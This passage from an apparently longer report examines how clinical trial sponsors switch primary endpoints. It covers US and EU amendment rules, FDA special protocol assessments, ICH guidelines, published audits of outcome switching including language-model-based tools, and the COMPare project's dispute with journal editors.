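A sponsor can make the comparison useless by registering late. If the asthma company first registered its trial in June 2026, it could enter days off work as the primary outcome, and the registry entry, its history and the paper would all match. The ICMJE's deadline is meant to prevent this, but many other journals have been slower to adopt one. Hopewell and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which only 78 of 168 high-impact medical journals required registration of all recent trials, and a 2019 survey in which 53 of 82 surgical journals required registration in advance.

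An early entry can also be too vague to be useful. Hopewell and colleagues warn that registry records often leave much of the protocol and statistical analysis unclear. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 study that applied eight definitions of bleeding to the data from one randomised trial. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups and equals 1 if they are the same, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. A sponsor that had registered only "bleeding" could have reported either a large benefit or almost none without contradicting its entry. The study did not establish that anyone had done so in the original trial.

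Nobody has to verify the reasons authors give, either. CONSORT is a guide to reporting, and Hopewell and colleagues stress that it is not a tool for assessing quality. A company that changed its endpoint after seeing the results could attribute the change to new evidence and still appear to satisfy item 10. When Goldacre and colleagues audited trials, they likewise counted any openly declared change as correct reporting, without judging whether the reason was valid. This kept their audit objective, but it also meant a trial could pass even if its reason for the change was poor.

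Finally, authors can leave out the disclosure if the journal does not insist on it. Goldacre and colleagues count 585 journals that endorse CONSORT, yet all five leading journals they examined had published trials that breached it. An editor can return or reject such a paper, but a journal's endorsement does not guarantee that anyone will compare the paper with the registry before publication.

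## Amendment rules that require approval for a change

Registration and reporting rules allow a sponsor to change an endpoint at any time, as long as it leaves a record of the change. Drug law is stricter about trials that are still running, and requires sponsors to get approval from people outside the company before making some changes.

### Amending a protocol in the United States

Before a company gives an unapproved drug to volunteers in the United States, it normally files an investigational new drug application with the FDA, which includes the trial's protocol. Section 312.30 of the federal regulations sets out how the company can change the protocol afterwards.

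The sponsor must first decide whether a change needs a protocol amendment. In a phase 1 trial, an amendment is needed only for a change that significantly affects participants' safety. In phases 2 and 3, which test whether the drug works, the sponsor must also submit one for any change that significantly affects the scope of the investigation or the scientific quality of the study. The regulation's examples include a higher dose, a significantly larger number of participants, and adding or dropping a control group. They don't include a new primary endpoint, but the endpoint determines what the trial can show, so a sponsor could hardly claim that replacing it didn't affect the study's scientific quality. Smaller changes, such as rewording a symptom questionnaire, leave more room for argument, and the sponsor is the first to judge them.

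The amendment can be short. The sponsor labels it as a change in protocol, describes the change briefly, and cites the date and number of the submission that contained the existing protocol. If the sponsor relies on technical information to support a clinically significant change, it may have to say where that information is. Otherwise, the sponsor does not have to give reasons. A sponsor that wants the FDA's opinion has to ask for it and list its questions.

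The sponsor can put the change into effect once it has submitted the change to the FDA for review and obtained approval from the institutional review board, the American name for the ethics committee that oversees a trial. It can do these in either order. The FDA does not have to approve the change, and section 312.30 sets no waiting period, so a company could submit the amendment on Monday, get the board's approval on Tuesday and start on Wednesday. FDA reviewers who object can raise the matter afterwards or, if the problem is serious enough, suspend the trial with an order called a clinical hold.

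This is a weaker check on endpoint changes than it may seem. An ethics board's main task is to protect participants, and counting hospital admissions instead of all severe attacks puts no patient in the asthma trial at extra risk. A board could reasonably approve the change without asking why the company wants it. Section 312.30 also does not require the sponsor to tell the board whether anyone has seen unblinded results, so the board may be unable to apply Evans's test of independence.

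A federal rule cited by the National Library of Medicine also sets a deadline for updating the public registry when a trial's staff tell participants about an amendment's changes. The relevant parts of the trial's entry must be up to date within 30 days of the board's approval, or of the first approval if several boards oversee the trial. A new endpoint could fall outside this rule if the staff had no reason to mention it to participants.

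### Substantial modifications in the European Union

Under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a sponsor may make a "substantial modification" to a clinical trial only after the authorities have approved it. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex defines this as any change made after the trial's authorisation that is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights "or on the reliability and robustness of the data". A new primary endpoint can therefore qualify even if it doesn't affect participants' safety.

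The sponsor must explain a change more fully than in the United States. Its application must describe the change and the reasons for it, include supporting data where necessary, and set out the consequences for participants and for the reliability of the results. The regulation's second annex also calls for an extract that shows the old and new wording in tracked changes, with an explanation. A reviewer of the asthma trial would see that "severe attacks" had become "attacks needing a hospital stay" without comparing two long documents.

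Many trials run in several countries, and one of these, the reporting member state, leads the review. It assesses the scientific side for all of them, including the expected benefits and the risks, and a change of endpoint would normally belong here. Each country separately assesses matters such as consent, payments to participants and data protection on its own territory. For a complete application about the scientific side of a multinational trial, these are the time limits:

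| Step | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| The reporting country checks the application | 6 |
| It makes an initial assessment | 19 |
| All the countries concerned review the application together | 12 |
| The reporting country completes its report | 7 |
| Each country notifies the sponsor of its decision | 5 |
| Total | 49 |

The reporting country can add up to 31 days if it needs more information from the sponsor. The sponsor then has at most 12 days to reply, or its application lapses. For some products, including advanced therapies such as gene therapy, the reporting country can take a further 50 days to consult experts. During the review, the sponsor has to follow its existing protocol.

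If the reporting country finds the change unacceptable, no country may authorise it. If the reporting country accepts the change, another country can disagree only if its patients would receive worse treatment than in normal practice, the change would infringe certain national laws, or that country raised concerns about safety or the reliability of the data during the review. A country must also refuse if an ethics committee has given a negative opinion that is valid nationwide, and it must offer the sponsor an appeal. If a country misses the deadline for its decision, the reporting country's conclusion applies, so an authority cannot block a change by failing to answer.

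The people who assess the application must not have financial or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and they declare their financial interests every year. Anthropic's board, by contrast, belongs to the company whose thresholds it approves. But European sponsors, like American ones, are the first to judge whether a change is large enough to need approval.

The European Commission proposed revisions to these rules in December 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026), the revisions would keep the test of substantial impact and add a definition of a "parallel" modification, one that a sponsor submits before an authority has ruled on its previous request.

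### Changes that cannot wait

Suppose two patients in the asthma trial develop liver failure in the fifth month, and their doctors suspect the tablet. Seven weeks would be too long to wait for permission to protect the other patients, so both legal systems let the company act first and report afterwards.

In the United States, a sponsor may immediately make a change intended to eliminate "an apparent immediate hazard" to participants. Because the hazard only has to be apparent, a sponsor can, for example, stop giving a tablet to patients with abnormal liver tests before proving that the tablet caused another patient's liver failure. The sponsor must then notify the FDA through a protocol amendment and inform the ethics board.

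Article 54 of the European regulation requires the sponsor and the investigator to take appropriate urgent measures to protect participants when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance between benefit and risk. The sponsor must notify the countries concerned within seven days of those measures. Article 54 leaves the ordinary approval procedure in force, so a sponsor would still have to apply to make an emergency measure a lasting, substantial change to its protocol.

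Protective changes can thus move faster than others, because patients may die if the sponsor waits for approval and the danger is real. A sponsor that stops treatment over a false alarm loses data and money, but reviewers can let it resume. The exception is also difficult to exploit for commercial gain, because a sponsor that invokes it has to tell the regulator that its trial looks dangerous.

A company can skip the wait for approval only when there is an immediate hazard, so other safety changes still have to wait. Section 312.30 lists a new test to monitor side effects among the changes that need an amendment, so a company that wants to add routine liver tests has to wait for the ethics board, just as it would if it wanted to raise the dose. A new endpoint could not qualify for the exception because it does not protect anyone from a hazard. But an urgent safety measure can still affect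 the endpoint's result. If many patients stop taking the tablet early, the trial no longer compares quite the treatments it planned to compare.

### A design agreed in advance

Sponsors also risk spending years on a trial, only for the FDA to decide at the end that the endpoint was the wrong one. Since 1997, US law has allowed them to seek a written agreement with the FDA on the design before the trial begins. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) explains the procedure.

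The sponsor normally meets with the FDA first, then submits the complete protocol, the planned statistical analysis and specific questions. The review period is 45 days. If they agree, the FDA confirms in writing that it accepts critical elements of the design, such as who can enter the trial, the dose, the endpoints and the planned analyses. A trial that has already begun is not eligible, so a sponsor cannot use the process to get the FDA's agreement to an endpoint it chose after patients had started treatment.

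Agreement on the design limits the FDA's freedom to reconsider whether severe attacks were the right outcome to count, but it does not guarantee that the agency will approve the drug. The asthma tablet could succeed on the agreed endpoint and still prove too toxic.

After testing begins, the FDA can change the agreement only if the sponsor consents in writing, or if the director of the reviewing division decides that "a substantial scientific issue" has emerged since the trial began. The issue must be essential to determining whether the drug is safe or effective. For example, new data might cast doubt on the endpoint's clinical relevance, or doctors might have changed how they diagnose or treat the disease. The FDA can also withdraw if the sponsor gave it false information or left out relevant facts.

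These grounds are limited, but the FDA can interpret them fairly broadly. It describes its examples as incomplete and counts a "reevaluation" of existing knowledge as a possible reason, so it might withdraw without any new data. The procedure offers some protection against hasty decisions. The division director has to notify the company in writing, give the reasons, and offer a meeting where the company can respond. The agency may also consult outside experts before deciding. If the agency withdraws, the company can have another meeting and, if it still disagrees, pursue a formal dispute.

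The FDA's drug centre rescinded fewer than 1% of the more than 1,000 agreements it made between 1997 and 2016. One of the rescinded agreements covered Amarin's ANCHOR trial, which used the level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, as a surrogate endpoint for the risk of heart disease. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the FDA had concluded that this surrogate was no longer acceptable.

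FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments* argues that the process loses value each time the FDA withdraws from an agreement, particularly when the trial is complete or nearly so. Withdrawing that late does hurt the company most. But if the science has changed, holding the FDA to the agreement could mean approving a drug because it improves a measure that no longer predicts whether patients will benefit. The FDA also says it does not want volunteers to join trials that can no longer achieve their regulatory purpose. That is a good reason to withdraw early, but a much weaker one once the last patient has finished.

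The sponsor can depart from the agreement more freely than the FDA can. But if it changes the endpoint or the trial population without the agency's consent, the FDA is no longer bound and will judge the results on their merits. The two sides can also agree to a change in writing, and the modified agreement then binds the FDA as firmly as the original did.

### What the international guidelines add

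Neither amendment rule contains detailed criteria for judging a late change of endpoint. For those, reviewers can turn to the common guidelines that regulators and the drug industry develop through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The FDA treats these guidelines as non-binding recommendations. *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, by Bretz, Rantell and Koch, cites European Union legislation that requires companies seeking approval for a medicine to take scientific guidelines into account.

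The FDA's view that redefining a primary endpoint after unblinding is almost always unacceptable comes from ICH E9, the statistical guideline of 1998. E9 does allow statisticians to revise the analysis plan after reviewing blinded data, as long as they finalise it before anyone breaks the blind and record when each happened. The staff who run the trial should not see the results of interim analyses. If a sponsor carries out an unplanned interim analysis, its report should explain why the analysis was necessary, how far it had to break the blind and how much bias might have resulted.

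Under E6(R3), the standard for running trials, sponsors and investigators should keep results confidential by defining who may have access to unblinded information and documenting any unblinding, including accidents. An inspector can then check these records when a company claims that the people who changed its endpoint knew nothing of the results. The records are only as reliable as the people who keep them, but a false record is riskier for a company than a vague sentence in a journal article.

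The newest guideline, E20, covers adaptive designs, which allow what EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* calls "pre-specified modifications" based on an interim analysis. Suppose the asthma company tests two doses and writes into its protocol that it will drop the weaker one halfway through. Someone then has to look at unblinded results and act on them. This would be alarming if the company had improvised it, but the protocol already states what that person will examine and what may change, so statisticians can allow for it in the analysis. The company has set the rule for making the change in advance, without yet knowing which dose it will drop.

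If a sponsor thinks of a better idea in the eighth month, E20 does not apply, because the sponsor did not plan the change in advance. The sponsor must follow the amendment rules and E9 instead.

E20 is also less settled than the other two guidelines. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft that ICH members endorsed for consultation on 25 June 2025. The FDA issued it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), labeled "Not for implementation". Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, reports in its notice *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* that the ICH's assembly adopted one final guideline at its June 2026 meeting, an annex to E6(R3).

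Drug companies have generally praised the draft, but Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that they object to having to justify choosing an adaptive design, which they say takes more effort than justifying a conventional one. Some extra effort seems reasonable, because in an adaptive trial someone sees the results while there is still time to act on them.

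### The regulator decides which results count

Sponsors have more reason to follow these rules because ignoring them could keep a drug off the market. The FDA has seldom taken formal action against sponsors that fail to post results, but it can enforce a primary endpoint without prosecuting anyone. A company that wants approval has to submit its results to the agency, which decides which of them support the claim and can refuse approval if it is unconvinced.

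The Physicians' Health Study, an aspirin trial, shows how far this power extends. Its finding on heart attacks was of obvious medical importance but did not persuade the FDA. The finding had emerged by the time the data monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial because a benefit on its primary endpoint, death from any cause, was unlikely.

Nothing in Evans's account suggests that the investigators had hidden or switched anything, so the refusal did not depend on a finding of misconduct. If a regulator accepted a second endpoint after disappointing results on the first, other sponsors would be encouraged to look for second endpoints of their own. Such strictness means the agency will sometimes reject a true claim. Aspirin was already on sale, so the decision restricted what manufacturers could claim for it but did not stop doctors from prescribing it.

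If a sponsor breaks a special protocol agreement by changing its endpoint, the FDA says it will still review the data and that the change may not rule out approval. The agency may therefore consider a strong scientific reason for the change, but the sponsor cannot count on this. A company that has spent years on a trial has good reason to ask first.

The power to withhold approval affects only sponsors that need approval. A university comparing two long-established treatments may never ask the FDA for anything, and its results reach doctors through journals. Companies also publish in journals, so even if an FDA reviewer who has the original protocol disregards a switched endpoint, the company can still present that endpoint to doctors as the main result in a paper about the same trial.

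## Audits of switched outcomes and the COMPare project

Auditors measure how often published endpoints differ from planned ones by comparing a batch of published trials with their plans and counting the mismatches.

### Plans compared with papers

An-Wen Chan, who later helped write the explanation of CONSORT 2025, and colleagues published two such audits based on trial protocols in 2004, before journals required registration. One covered 102 Danish trials. The auditors could compare primary outcomes for 82 of them, and in 51 of those (62%) the researchers had changed, dropped or added at least one, according to *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*. The other covered 48 trials funded by the Canadian government. The primary outcome differed from the protocol in 40% of them, and 42 of the 48 papers left out at least one measure of the treatment's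 benefit.

*Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* cites a review of early audits in which the odds that researchers fully reported an outcome were 2.2 to 4.7 times higher if the result was statistically significant.

Once registration became common, auditors could use registry entries instead of protocols. In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues examined 147 adequately registered trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. In 46 of them (31%), the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. Prieto and colleagues report that the auditors could determine what kind of result the change favoured in only 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a significant result. The other papers did not give enough information. Papers that omit an outcome usually omit its result too, so the most effective switches are also the hardest to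 assess.

*Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 such audits, including Mathieu's. In the median audit, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials. Half of the audits had rates between 17% and 45%, and the full range was from 0% (0 of 66 trials) to 100% (1 of 1). Jones and colleagues judged most of the audits to be at moderate or high risk of bias.

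Some of this variation comes from which registry entry the audits used. The median rose to 41% in the audits that used outcomes registered before the trial began, as one would expect if some sponsors later edit their entries to match their papers.

A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), searched the literature up to the end of 2019 and covered more than 6,000 publications, mostly in medicine. It estimated the average share of studies with a discrepancy at between 29% and 37% for primary outcomes and between 50% and 75% for secondary outcomes. In a new group of studies, the rate for primary outcomes could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 68%, so although "about a third" is a fair summary of the literature, it is a poor forecast for any particular field or journal.

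All these figures leave out trials that nobody could check. Prieto and colleagues describe an audit of 600 trials in which the auditors found a protocol or registry record for only 123. They judged 110 of the 123 to be free of bias in reporting the primary outcome, and only six to be at high risk. This result is much more reassuring than those of the other audits, partly because the auditors judged the risk of bias rather than counting every mismatch. But they could not assess the other 477 trials, and researchers who file a plan that others can find may be more careful than those who don't.

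### Larger effects where the endpoint changed

If researchers switch to outcomes that make a treatment look better, trials with changed outcomes should report larger benefits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, using a random sample of 559 trials published between 2011 and 2015 in any journal and any field of medicine. They excluded 170 because the trial researchers had not registered them, had registered them only after they ended, or had not clearly described a primary outcome. Of the remaining 389, 130 (33%) had changed a primary outcome. The most common change was to omit the registered outcome or stop calling it primary (66 trials), followed by introducing a new primary outcome (40).

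Chen and colleagues could calculate the size of the effect in 338 trials. They expressed each result as an odds ratio, with a ratio below 1 favouring the treatment under test. On average, the odds ratio in trials with a changed endpoint was 0.84 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), which they describe as a 16% larger effect. For example, if the typical odds ratio was 0.80 without a change, it would be about 0.67 with one. Adjusting for differences such as funding and study design widened the gap slightly.

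When Chen and colleagues excluded the 74 trials with more than two treatment groups, the figure rose to 0.96, which is compatible with no difference. Trials with several groups offer more comparisons to choose from, so switching may distort their results more, but a finding that depends on a fifth of the sample needs confirmation. The trials with changed endpoints also differed in other ways. For instance, more of them did not analyse all patients in their assigned groups, or did not make clear whether they had. An audit like this can show that changed endpoints are associated with larger effects, but not how large the effects would have been if the researchers had kept to their plans.

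Prieto and colleagues cite an analysis of 13,238 completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, in which changing the primary outcome after the trial ended was associated with reporting a significant result. They also cite a 2022 study of meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. Correcting for suspected selective reporting reduced the estimated benefit by at least a fifth in 23% of the meta-analyses. Eight of 42 meta-analyses that had originally found a significant effect no longer did after the correction.

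The audits give little evidence that industry-funded trials switch outcomes more often than others. Of nine audits in the review by Jones and colleagues that compared the two groups, eight found no clear difference, and one found fewer discrepancies in industry-funded trials. In Chen's sample, companies were the sole funders of 26% of the trials with a changed endpoint and 45% of those without. Academics also have reasons to want a striking result, and regulators' scrutiny of companies may explain the difference, though neither study tested this.

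### COVID-19 trials and other recent audits

*Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) audited drug trials from the first 17 months of the pandemic. It found switched primary outcomes in 104 (49%) of the 212 trials where they could be compared. In 39 of these, the trial researchers had completely replaced the primary outcome or outcomes. In another 21, they had kept the outcome but changed when or how they measured it, for example by reporting patients' condition on day 15 instead of day 7.

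Many of these changes may have been sensible. Doctors were learning about a new disease as they treated it, and outside evidence could justify a new endpoint, as it did in ACTT-1. But only 16 of the 104 reports disclosed and justified the switch, and even that count is lenient, because Kapp and colleagues accepted any acknowledgement of the changed outcome as a justification. Readers of the other 88 reports cannot tell whether the investigators changed the outcome in response to new evidence or to disappointing results.

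Peer review rarely corrected switched outcomes. Kapp and colleagues followed 78 trials first posted as preprints and later published in journals. In the 69 whose two versions they could compare, the primary outcomes were no closer to the registered ones after review, though one journal version added a justification for the difference.

Audits of single specialties have found similar problems. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, found a discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (27%) in journals on digestive and liver disease, most often in the time of measurement. The rate did not differ clearly between prestigious and obscure journals. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found suspected outcome reporting bias in 138 of 287 trials.

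Two audits from 2026 show again how much the measured rate of outcome switching depends on the method. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found different primary outcomes in only 8 of 45 trials, but it compared each paper with the final registry entry, which the sponsor could already have edited to match. Secondary outcomes differed in 30 trials. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* covered 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. The researchers had registered only 13 of them in advance, and they registered a single primary outcome and reported it unaltered in only four of those 13.

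### Audits by language model

An audit takes so much work that most have covered fewer than 200 trials. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to compare the last registry entry from before a trial began with the latest one, which includes the posted results. The models break each outcome into parts such as the instrument, the cut-off and the time of measurement, match the outcomes across the two entries and check whether each part has changed.

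Ying and colleagues tested the program on 150 trials with 2,292 outcomes, using OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025. It detected 97% of the outcomes that human raters considered changed, and 95% of those it flagged had changed. It also caught every outcome that moved between the primary and secondary lists. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. One weakness of the test is that the human raters saw a model's answer while forming their own, so they may sometimes have deferred to it.

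At that price, auditors could check the whole registry. But the program only compares registry entries with each other, so it would miss a company that posts its planned outcomes faithfully on ClinicalTrials.gov and then promotes a different one in a journal. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool that compares registrations with papers, and says people seldom do this by hand because it is slow and easy to put off. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether models without special training can tell if two descriptions refer to the same outcome.

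The most troubling finding by Ying and colleagues is that, in 75 trials that human raters examined closely, 469 of 538 outcomes registered in advance (87%) lacked at least one detail needed to define them. Most often, it was unclear whether the researchers would analyse the outcome as a quantity, such as an average score, or as a category, such as the share of patients who improved. In the latest entries, only about a quarter of outcomes were incomplete. The sponsors had filled in most of the gaps, but comparing the two versions does not show whether they did so before or after seeing results.

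An auditor who finds that "pain" has become "a fall of at least 30% in pain score at week 12" will usually record a clearer definition rather than a switch, even if the researchers chose that definition because it gave the best result. Audits therefore miss switches hidden by vague plans, and the 87% figure means there could be many of them.

Ying and colleagues also say that their program cannot determine whether a change was important or scientifically justified, and that it does not account for when the change happened. They suggest that regulators could use it to pick out changes for people to review.

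### COMPare's six weeks

Most audits of outcome switching report the percentage of trials affected but don't try to correct individual papers. In 2015, a team at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, led by the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre, set out to correct papers as they appeared. Their project, COMPare, covered every trial published in five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November that year. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT.

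One researcher extracted the planned and reported outcomes for each trial, a second checked them, and a senior academic then repeated the work. If a planned outcome was missing or an unplanned one appeared, the team wrote to the journal, usually within two weeks of publication. The letters listed the discrepancies and pointed out the breach of CONSORT, but did not comment on the trialists' motives. The team accepted any change the trialists had openly declared to readers, so disclosure was enough to avoid a letter.

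Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. Goldacre and colleagues give these results for each journal:

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 11 | 0 |
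| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 450 of 818 | 58 | 23 |

A single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to receive a letter and count toward the 87%, and the average trial had more than 13 planned outcomes. Only 13 trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues compare this 19% with the 31% in the review by Jones and colleagues, and say they found fewer discrepancies than earlier auditors. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 31% also includes primary outcomes that researchers had added, demoted or measured at a different time.

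The papers also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not labelled as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only 14% of the outcomes they added.

The differences between journals are less certain. The *BMJ* published only three trials in the six weeks, so its poor score on primary outcomes is based on just four outcomes. However, an earlier audit cited by Prieto and colleagues found discrepancies in more trials in the *BMJ* (18 of 39) than in *JAMA* (7 of 36). COMPare sampled only prestigious journals, and other journals may do better or worse.

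The journals published 23 of COMPare's 58 letters (40%), with a median delay of 99 days. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit a letter but took between 40 and 257 days to print COMPare's, and doctors read the papers without the corrections in the meantime. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted the letters they received online immediately. The project led to one formal correction of a trial's outcomes, a 149-word notice in the *BMJ*.

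COMPare's team published its coding of every outcome, and trialists found two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had reported. In both cases, the team had overlooked an outcome that appeared in the paper's text under a different name. The resulting error rate of 0.26% is a minimum because it counts only the errors that someone pointed out, and Goldacre and colleagues acknowledge that others may remain.

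The COMPare team also changed its own protocol. It dropped a plan to send journals corrected tables and figures, which proved impractical, and changed how long it would wait before posting letters online. At the end of the study, it added two outcomes. One was the number of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, which allowed comparison with earlier audits. The other was the number with a public protocol from before the trial began, added because editors had said that protocols were more reliable than registries. The team's paper declares both additions, which meets the standard it applied to the trials. The team also abandoned plans to continue monitoring after the six weeks, because the work was heavy and journals were rejecting most of the letters.

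### What the editors replied

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes and rejected every letter. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues published the correspondence, in which Dan Longo, a deputy editor, wrote that the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. CONSORT's organisers nonetheless listed the journal as an endorser. Longo added that there was no space to report every secondary outcome, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry.

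The team replied that such a comparison takes hours and that readers assume someone has already done it. As for space, the reports of the journal's 22 trials left out 214 planned secondary outcomes but included 63 undeclared new ones. Longo's position is still more reasonable than it may sound, because the journal nearly always reported primary endpoints correctly. Also, 19 of the 22 trials had a public protocol from before they began, far more than at any other journal, so a reader with a few hours could check the outcomes.

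The journal also gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one case, the planned outcome was whether the virus was undetectable four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors had pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment.

*JAMA* published none of COMPare's letters either. Its editors complained that the letters were repetitive and too vague, and said they would not ordinarily consider a letter that only pointed out unreported secondary outcomes. The team removed the repetition and listed each misreported outcome in later letters, but *JAMA* did not print those or reply. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters COMPare sent it, alongside replies from the trialists, but its editors never gave their own view.

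The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made the fullest case against COMPare. They argued that planned outcomes are sometimes poor, and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". In their view, a trial may have registered a laboratory measure when results on patients' health are available, and a good editor should then insist on the health results. Researchers also change their plans for legitimate reasons, including advice from an ethics board, too few events and requests from peer reviewers. The editors thought registry entries were too often vague or outdated to serve as a standard, and feared that COMPare's rigid scoring would make honest researchers look guilty of misconduct.

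Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, answered the *Annals* editors almost line by line. He agreed that a change can be justified and said he did not regard switching as evidence of misconduct. He objected that the journal had not told readers about the changes, which they need to know to interpret the p-values even if the editors chose the outcomes wisely. The editors said they asked authors to declare such changes, but authors had declared only 6% of the new outcomes in the *Annals* trials. Goldacre agreed that many registry entries were poor, but the protocols the editors preferred were worse for outsiders, because none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before it began.

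Two of those trials show where each side had the stronger argument. In the first, by Gepner and colleagues, the registered primary outcome was "glycaemic control". COMPare took this to mean HbA1c, a standard measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The paper reported HbA1c as a secondary outcome, with no significant change. Its primary outcomes included fasting blood sugar and an index of insulin resistance, which both showed significant results but were not mentioned in the registry entry. The editors said the authors had defined glycaemic control differently. That could be true, but a registry entry that lets authors define their endpoint after the results are in does not protect against chance findings.

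The editors had a better argument about MacPherson's trial of treatments for neck pain. The registry listed measurements at 3, 6 and 12 months. A protocol published more than a year after the trial began, but two years before its results, named 12 months as the primary time point, and the paper followed it. COMPare marked this as incorrect because the protocol was published after the trial began. The team applied its rule consistently, and the authors should have declared the change. But Evans's test is whether anyone choosing the 12-month measurement could have known the results, which can't be determined from the trial's start date.

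The dispute between *Annals* and COMPare continued for months. *Annals* posted the same warning against COMPare's assessments under four of the five letters, and declined to print the team's response to the journal's critique. Goldacre had complained that the critique was unsigned, but the disclosures in the printed version, *Discrepancies between prespecified and reported outcomes* (2016), name the editor in chief, Christine Laine, and six colleagues. In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication. Lewis, in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols*, reported that the new rule followed COMPare's criticism, but the journal told reporters that it had already planned the change.

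In all these disputes, editors judged complaints about their own decisions. Goldacre and colleagues see this as a conflict of interest and note that people have long called for independent oversight of editors. They also warn that an appeals process could be slow or open to abuse by interest groups, and they know of no evidence on how well one would work.

### What the trialists replied

Twenty teams of trialists responded to the 23 published letters. Goldacre and colleagues found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all the replies. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy, usually with caveats. Three others apologised but wrongly said they should have updated the registry to match the paper, which would have hidden the change from anyone who did not open the entry's history.

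One of the stronger objections came from the team behind REEACT, a trial of computerised therapy for depression. They protested in the *BMJ* that they had described their protocol changes in a chapter of a longer public report. *Final response from the authors on the integrity of outcome reporting* said that being listed on a website that tracked switched outcomes was a serious charge. *Changes to pre-specified outcomes must be declared and explained* (Drysdale, Goldacre and Heneghan, 2016) maintained that the changes should have been declared in the trial paper itself. The REEACT team eventually accepted that the *BMJ* paper could have been clearer about the change to the primary outcome. A determined reader could have found the changes in the longer report, but most doctors would have read only the paper.

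Another team objected to the way COMPare counted outcomes. Their paper reported depression and anxiety scores at several points over two years, and COMPare counted each measurement as a separate outcome, for a total of 21 undeclared additions. CONSORT supports this approach, and choosing among time points gives researchers more chances to find a good result. But this team had reported the whole series. Those 21 outcomes appear to account for most of the 25 undeclared additions that COMPare counted in the *BMJ*, so the average of 5.4 per trial partly reflects how often researchers measured the same thing.

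The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, said they had signed and dated their analysis plan before unblinding. If so, they could not have chosen their endpoints to suit the results. COMPare replied that they still had to declare any change made after the trial began, and that the trial's registry entries and protocol, all from around the same time, listed different outcomes. Both points can be right, because a letter from COMPare showed that a paper had failed to tell readers about a change, which is a much weaker finding than that the change was biased.

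The team also could not tell why trialists had failed to disclose their changes, even after reading their explanations. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that some trialists may have misunderstood the rules, some may have been defending reporting they knew to be wrong, and some may not have wanted to learn rules that would show they were at fault. Researchers in earlier studies had interviewed trialists by telephone. Many seemed unaware that leaving out outcomes could distort the evidence, and some said they had not reported results because non-significant findings were uninteresting.

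## Tests of whether registration and checking reduce switching

Auditing trials for changed endpoints doesn't show how many there would have been without registration. To measure the effect of registration or checking, researchers have to compare trials or papers that had it with others that did not, and few have tried. Of the 89 articles covered by *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, 79 were purely observational, and COMPare was the only project that tried to correct papers already in print. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a wider review of attempts to make research more reliable, found that only 5 of 105 studies were randomised experiments.

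### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence for registration comes from large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) searched for every large NHLBI trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease between 1970 and 2012, defining large as direct costs above $500,000 a year, and analysed 55.

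| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary endpoint | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
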